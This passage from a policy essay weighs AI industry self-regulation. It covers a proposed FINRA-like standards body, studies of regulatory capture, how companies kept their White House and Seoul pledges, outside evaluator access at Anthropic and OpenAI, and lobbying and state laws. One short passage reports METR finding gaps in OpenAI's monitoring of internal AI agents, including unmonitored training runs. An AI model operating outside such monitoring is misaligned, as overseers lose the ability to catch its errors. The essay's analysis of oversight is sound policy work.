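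News since then has come mainly from the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) described deadlines that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic accepted in early December under a voluntary accord from September. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by the end of January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

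The Standards Authority was supposed to certify auditors, but unless it opens within weeks, the companies will choose theirs before it can certify any. The accord does cover Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed the draft executive order. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force behind the accord, used to run the SEC and so knows FINRA well. But he is collecting promises, and the accord gives him no power to punish a company that breaks one.

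### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA's power comes from federal securities law, and its rules are legally binding on brokerage firms. The SEC must approve the rules and can "abrogate, add to, and delete from" them, as Thomas explains. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Because membership is compulsory, a firm that is expelled loses most of its business. By contrast, a company that left the Authority or was expelled from it could keep selling its model.

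The three companies can't give themselves FINRA's powers by agreement. Under the American private nondelegation doctrine, a self-regulatory organisation's rules cannot take legal effect without government approval. Members could sign contracts that include penalties, but those contracts would not bind a rival that did not sign. Thomas also wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety. Without one, a court might see the coordinated slowdown that Hassabis imagined as an agreement among competitors to restrict supply.

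Supervision has not made financial self-regulation reliable, either. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, experience with FINRA's predecessor showed that self-regulators weren't doing all that the public needed, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC more power to change their rules and enforce the law directly. Decades later, both FINRA and the SEC examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage without uncovering his fraud. Brokers and AI developers do different things, so these cases don't prove that an AI body would fail, but they suggest that the FINRA model needed more government involvement over time, while the Authority would begin with none.

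Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, drew a similar lesson in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…* (2026), written for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. Steele accepted that self-regulatory organisations could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few incumbents and their investors at the public's expense.

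Proponents such as Thomas can accept much of this, because they are defending a supervised body. They argue partly that good AI engineers cost roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas also expects companies to want their rivals inspected, and would let the supervisor write a rule itself if the industry failed to. *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a paper by the law professor Kevin Frazier, calls the case for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete, because audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly. Legal Theory Blog recommended the paper in *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

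*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* responds to the capture objection by arguing that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying, and that a self-regulatory organisation would replace this with a formal, public process. The claim that it would replace lobbying is optimistic, because a company with a seat on the board can still hire lobbyists. Thomas's better answer is to give independent governors a majority of the board, as FINRA does with 12 public governors to 10 from industry, and to let the supervisor decide who counts as a frontier developer. Thomas argues that incumbents would have an interest in setting that boundary to their own advantage.

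The three experts writing for the Council on Foreign Relations thought that a FINRA-inspired body reporting to the SEC could be reasonable, but worried about who would pay for it. They compared industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the firms whose securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They proposed that companies pay for shared testing equipment, but that only neutral, non-industry money pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean. They also warned that the public would not trust a body that tests for what companies and security agencies fear while ignoring jobs, privacy and inequality.

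Most of these arguments favour the body Hassabis proposed in July, not the one the companies were planning in September. Thomas allows for a voluntary start before Congress acts, but even then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would approve the testing guidelines. The best defence of the September plan is probably that some shared testing is better than none while Washington remains divided. That is plausible, but it depends on the founders wanting a supervisor later as much as they did in July.

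### Wagner's criteria applied

None of these histories has a comparison case, so we can't know how the companies would have behaved without the Partnership or the Forum. Three bodies are also too few to separate the effect of a body's design from that of the politics of its time. Ben Wagner's six criteria for taking an ethics framework seriously avoid part of this problem because they concern how a body is set up rather than what it achieves. The entries for the Authority refer to the September 2026 plan.

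| Wagner's criterion | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involves outside stakeholders early and regularly | Partly. Nonprofits and academics are partners, but Access Now found civil society's role shrinking. | Weakly. Only developers can join, and the advisory board promised in 2023 has not appeared. | Not so far. Three companies drew up the plan and had not decided who else could join. |
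| Has independent external oversight | Weakly. People from nonprofits sit on the board, but they belong to the body they oversee. | No. Representatives of the member companies make up the operating board. | No government oversight. Whether the board will be independent cannot be judged. |
| Makes decisions transparently | Cannot be judged. The guidance is public, but the way partners settle disagreements mostly is not. | Cannot be judged. The publications are public, but the members' deliberations are not. | Cannot be judged. Most details of the plan come from unnamed sources. |
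| Has stable standards and justifies its choice of values | Partly. It has general principles and guidance on particular subjects. | Partly. Its definition of "frontier" is public, but the threshold moves with the leaders. | Cannot be judged. It has not published any standards. |
| Does not substitute ethics for fundamental rights | Disputed. Its principles oppose AI that violates human rights, but Access Now wanted red lines and did not get them. | Cannot be judged. Its work concerns large-scale safety and security risks more than individual rights. | Cannot be judged. |
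| States how its commitments relate to law, including conflicts | Cannot be judged for its guidance as a whole. | Cannot be judged. It comments on public policy, but that does not settle what members do in a conflict. | Not so far. Hassabis wanted the tests to become compulsory, but the September plan included no public authority that could require them. |

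## What interviews, news coding and company conduct show

### What policy experts reported

Much of the industry's influence on policy does not pass through the Partnership, the Forum or the planned Authority. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts, mostly in the United States, included a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank staff, and none then worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

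Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and remedies policymakers consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, such as private meetings and lobbying, came up in 13. Ten interviews covered influence over academics, and nine covered companies' control of information, mostly by withholding it.

Some of the experts described voluntary norms as a form of agenda-setting. One think-tank executive said that announcements like Anthropic's safety policy and the 2023 White House commitments in effect set "the agenda for regulation". The head of another think tank said that companies share examples of responsible practice partly to demonstrate "a reduced need for regulatory intervention". The second remark amounts to the charge that companies substitute voluntary norms for law. The first is compatible with the defence that voluntary norms are a first draft of law, and Wei and colleagues say that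 such agenda-setting is not always harmful.

Most of the experts who worried about capture expected it to produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of them thought this was not yet a goal because AI developers' products had not succeeded commercially. That reason is weaker now, since OpenAI and Anthropic were each worth close to $1 trillion by September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

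The interviews record what experts perceived. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, so nearly all of them thought it important, but that count doesn't measure how many policies it changed. The table may also have prompted some answers, and the sample is not random because the researchers found their experts partly through referrals. Most interviewees did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI had already been captured. Wei and colleagues count a policy as captured only if industry influence brought it about and it harms the public interest. In early 2024 the United States had hardly any AI policy to which this definition could be applied.

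### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to bribery. They coded 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances.

The 100 articles came from two different samples. Researchers chose the first 25 because they concerned regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the first three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act. The team sampled these from 181 relevant Reuters articles, narrowed down from more than 24,000 search results. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the hand-picked articles and 3 percent of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door between government and industry appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. The Reuters figures are the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though reporters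 covering a summit may have less to say about lobbyists.

Two of the 27 mechanisms, "ethics washing" and "standard setting in consortia", closely match charges against the industry's own bodies. In standard setting in consortia, a group of companies dictates practices without other stakeholders. It was not among the ten most frequent mechanisms, which made up half of all instances. Self-regulation was also rare among the narratives, the arguments that people in the articles used to justify industry influence. The most common narrative, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15.

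This is some evidence against the idea that companies mainly resist laws by pointing to their voluntary promises. In public, they seem to say more often that regulation is bad for business. But a study of news articles would miss much of what industry bodies do, because something like a Forum brief on biological risk thresholds is unlikely to make the news.

The coding was also difficult. Two people coded each article independently, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped the labels they could not agree on. This made the final list more careful, but another team might not produce the same one. Some of the categories are also broad. A company that ignores copyright law is counted, although breaking a law does not in itself meet Wei and colleagues' definition of capture.

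Birhane and colleagues say their study does not measure the extent of capture and cannot link the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency. The count of 249 can't support that conclusion by itself, because it reflects what journalists reported and how the coders classified it.

Evidence from companies' submissions to regulators is more mixed. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. They found little support, in the comments alone, for the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical material. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses, which relied mostly on websites.

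This agrees with the interviews on one point, because only one of Wei and colleagues' experts mentioned information overload. It is also compatible with the worry, raised by nine of the experts, that companies withhold information, since a company doing so has no reason to cite sources for regulators. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which companies make assertions and leave their associations to argue in the terms that agencies use. They could not test whether any of this changed a regulator's mind.

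### Scoring the White House promises

Companies' conduct is better evidence for or against ethics-washing than people's opinions of the companies. In 2023 the Biden White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple signed in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and report publicly on safety. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked them against what each company had disclosed by the end of 2024.

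The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74 percent against 41 percent for the other ten companies. These scores do not show that the Forum makes companies behave better. Its members are the largest developers of frontier models, for which the White House wrote the commitments, and some of the other companies hardly develop models at all. Membership also directly helped companies earn one of the 30 points, though that explains only about three percentage points of the gap. Still, if membership were purely for show, one might have expected members to score no better than the others.

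A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The scoring was generous in other respects. Companies that make no images or audio could get full marks for labelling such content as AI-generated, and Meta got a point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety groups, despite concerns that its encryption prevents the detection of abuse. Wang and colleagues also could not know what the companies would have done without the commitments, and they recommend that future commitments require companies to report what they changed.

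At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies pledged to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts 20 signatories and reports that eight had not published a framework. Publishing a document is one of the easiest promises a company can keep, so this is a poor result, although the companies that did publish include most of the leading American developers.

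### Two disputed promises

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety testing. It called this version experimental and published a short summary of its tests about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI UK, that accused the company of violating its international pledges. Google replied that it was keeping them. It had shared the model with the UK's AI Security Institute and outside experts, but acknowledged that the Institute got it only after the release.

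The dispute is partly about whether an "experimental" model counts as deployed if the public can use it. The Seoul text asks companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google could have done that without publishing anything. But outsiders couldn't check, and they would have needed the report most in the first weeks of public use. Because the pledge was voluntary, Google could interpret it for itself, whereas a statute could have defined deployment and set a deadline.

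Anthropic's case is different because the company changed its promise openly. It had committed in its safety policy to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the less careful ones would set the pace. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement in November that cited the change as one reason to call Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

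Anthropic's argument may well be right about a race, but it also supports a law, since a legal duty to pause would bind its rivals too. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design among the governance schemes it compares, partly because companies revise them unilaterally and partly because one lab's weaker standards put pressure on the rest. A costly pause would have been good evidence against the ethics-washing charge, but Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause before anyone could see whether the company would honor it.

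The arrangements Anthropic and OpenAI made with outside organisations late in 2026 are harder to dismiss. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and companies' safety measures, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations also publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

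METR reported that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. It also reported gaps in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, including reinforcement learning runs that nobody monitored when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. A company that only wanted to look responsible would have little reason to let outsiders publish such criticism.

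The arrangement still depends on the companies' consent. METR's November assessment of Anthropic relied on internal data, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could have helped other developers move faster. That may be a good reason, but readers have to trust METR's account of what the evidence showed. No law requires either company to renew the access if a later report is more damaging.

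### What the companies lobbied for

The White House commitments were supposed to last until regulations covered the same issues, so the companies had at least formally accepted that law might follow. California tested that acceptance in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. It would also have let the state sue them over serious harm.

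The Forum's members split over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government, and Meta argued that the bill would deter developers from releasing open models. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

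The episode only partly supports the charge that voluntary commitments substitute for law. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, used those commitments to argue for it, saying it would require companies to do what they had already promised. Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill singled out models by their size and cost. He did not say that voluntary promises were enough, and he wrote that the state still needed enforceable safeguards.

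A clearer example came a year later, in August 2025, when California was considering a successor bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI said it wanted to avoid duplicate rules, which is a reasonable aim, but the proposal would have let a company satisfy state law by making a voluntary commitment to another authority.

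Some people in the industry care enough about AI regulation to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to Hashim and Irwin (2026) in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. The super PAC's backers say they want a single national standard in place of conflicting state laws.

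Stan calls these groups backed by OpenAI, but Hashim and Irwin name its president, Brockman, as the donor, and his money is not the company's. Andreessen Horowitz and Conway do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum either. Leading the Future is therefore good evidence of what some powerful investors want, but weaker evidence that Forum members sign pledges to escape laws. Meta is a more direct case because it set up its own super PACs to support state candidates friendly to the industry.

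Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave another $1 million to a super PAC with similar aims, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. NPR had already described the midterms as a contest between rival visions within the industry, in Bond and McDaniel's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* (2026). By October, Leading the Future reported no new donations for the quarter, while Curi (2026) described a surge in money on the AI safety side in *AI safety money floods into political races*.

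Because of these divisions, not all of the industry's political spending can be counted as opposition to regulation. Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, counted more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to industry-affiliated groups before the 2026 midterms, but the donors it names include Anthropic as well as OpenAI's leaders. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found a rise in lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* connects the rise to bipartisan criticism and the prospect of new rules, but a company can hire lobbyists to support a bill, weaken it or defeat it.

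Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. One congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore praise regulation in public while its trade association lobbies against it.

### When promises became duties

Several governments have nevertheless turned voluntary practices into law. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and many other developers already did.

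New York followed with the RAISE Act. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice under which developers of the most capable models write a safety framework and assess serious risks. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but the AI Act's underlying duties also apply to companies that do not sign. A company that wrote a safety framework because of a pledge in Seoul may now have to provide something similar to regulators in California and the EU.

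This is the best evidence for the defence that voluntary norms prepare the way for law, but it also shows what such laws may leave out. SB 53 dropped the outside audits that SB 1047 would have required. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor's amendments replaced this ban with duties close to California's. Birhane and colleagues cite a similar complaint that successive drafts of the EU code weakened it until human rights protections became optional.

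A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues why a large company might welcome this kind of law. If a statute codifies what the company already does, the company avoids new compliance costs while its competitors have to catch up. That motive would not make the law bad, since something has to make lagging companies publish their frameworks. But a law copied from company practice can have the same gaps. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. The law did not prevent this, because it requires developers to publish and follow a framework but lets them rewrite it if they publish the change and their reasons.

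The lobbying and the new laws don't establish whether voluntary commitments took the place of law, because neither shows what governments would have done if the companies had promised nothing. Without the White House commitments, Congress might have felt more pressure to act in 2023, or it might have done nothing, as it had for two decades on a general privacy law. Without company frameworks to copy, California might have passed a stricter bill than SB 53, or legislators might have had no workable text and passed nothing. The companies' political spending complicates the comparison further, since a super PAC can help defeat a bill whether or not its donors have signed a pledge.
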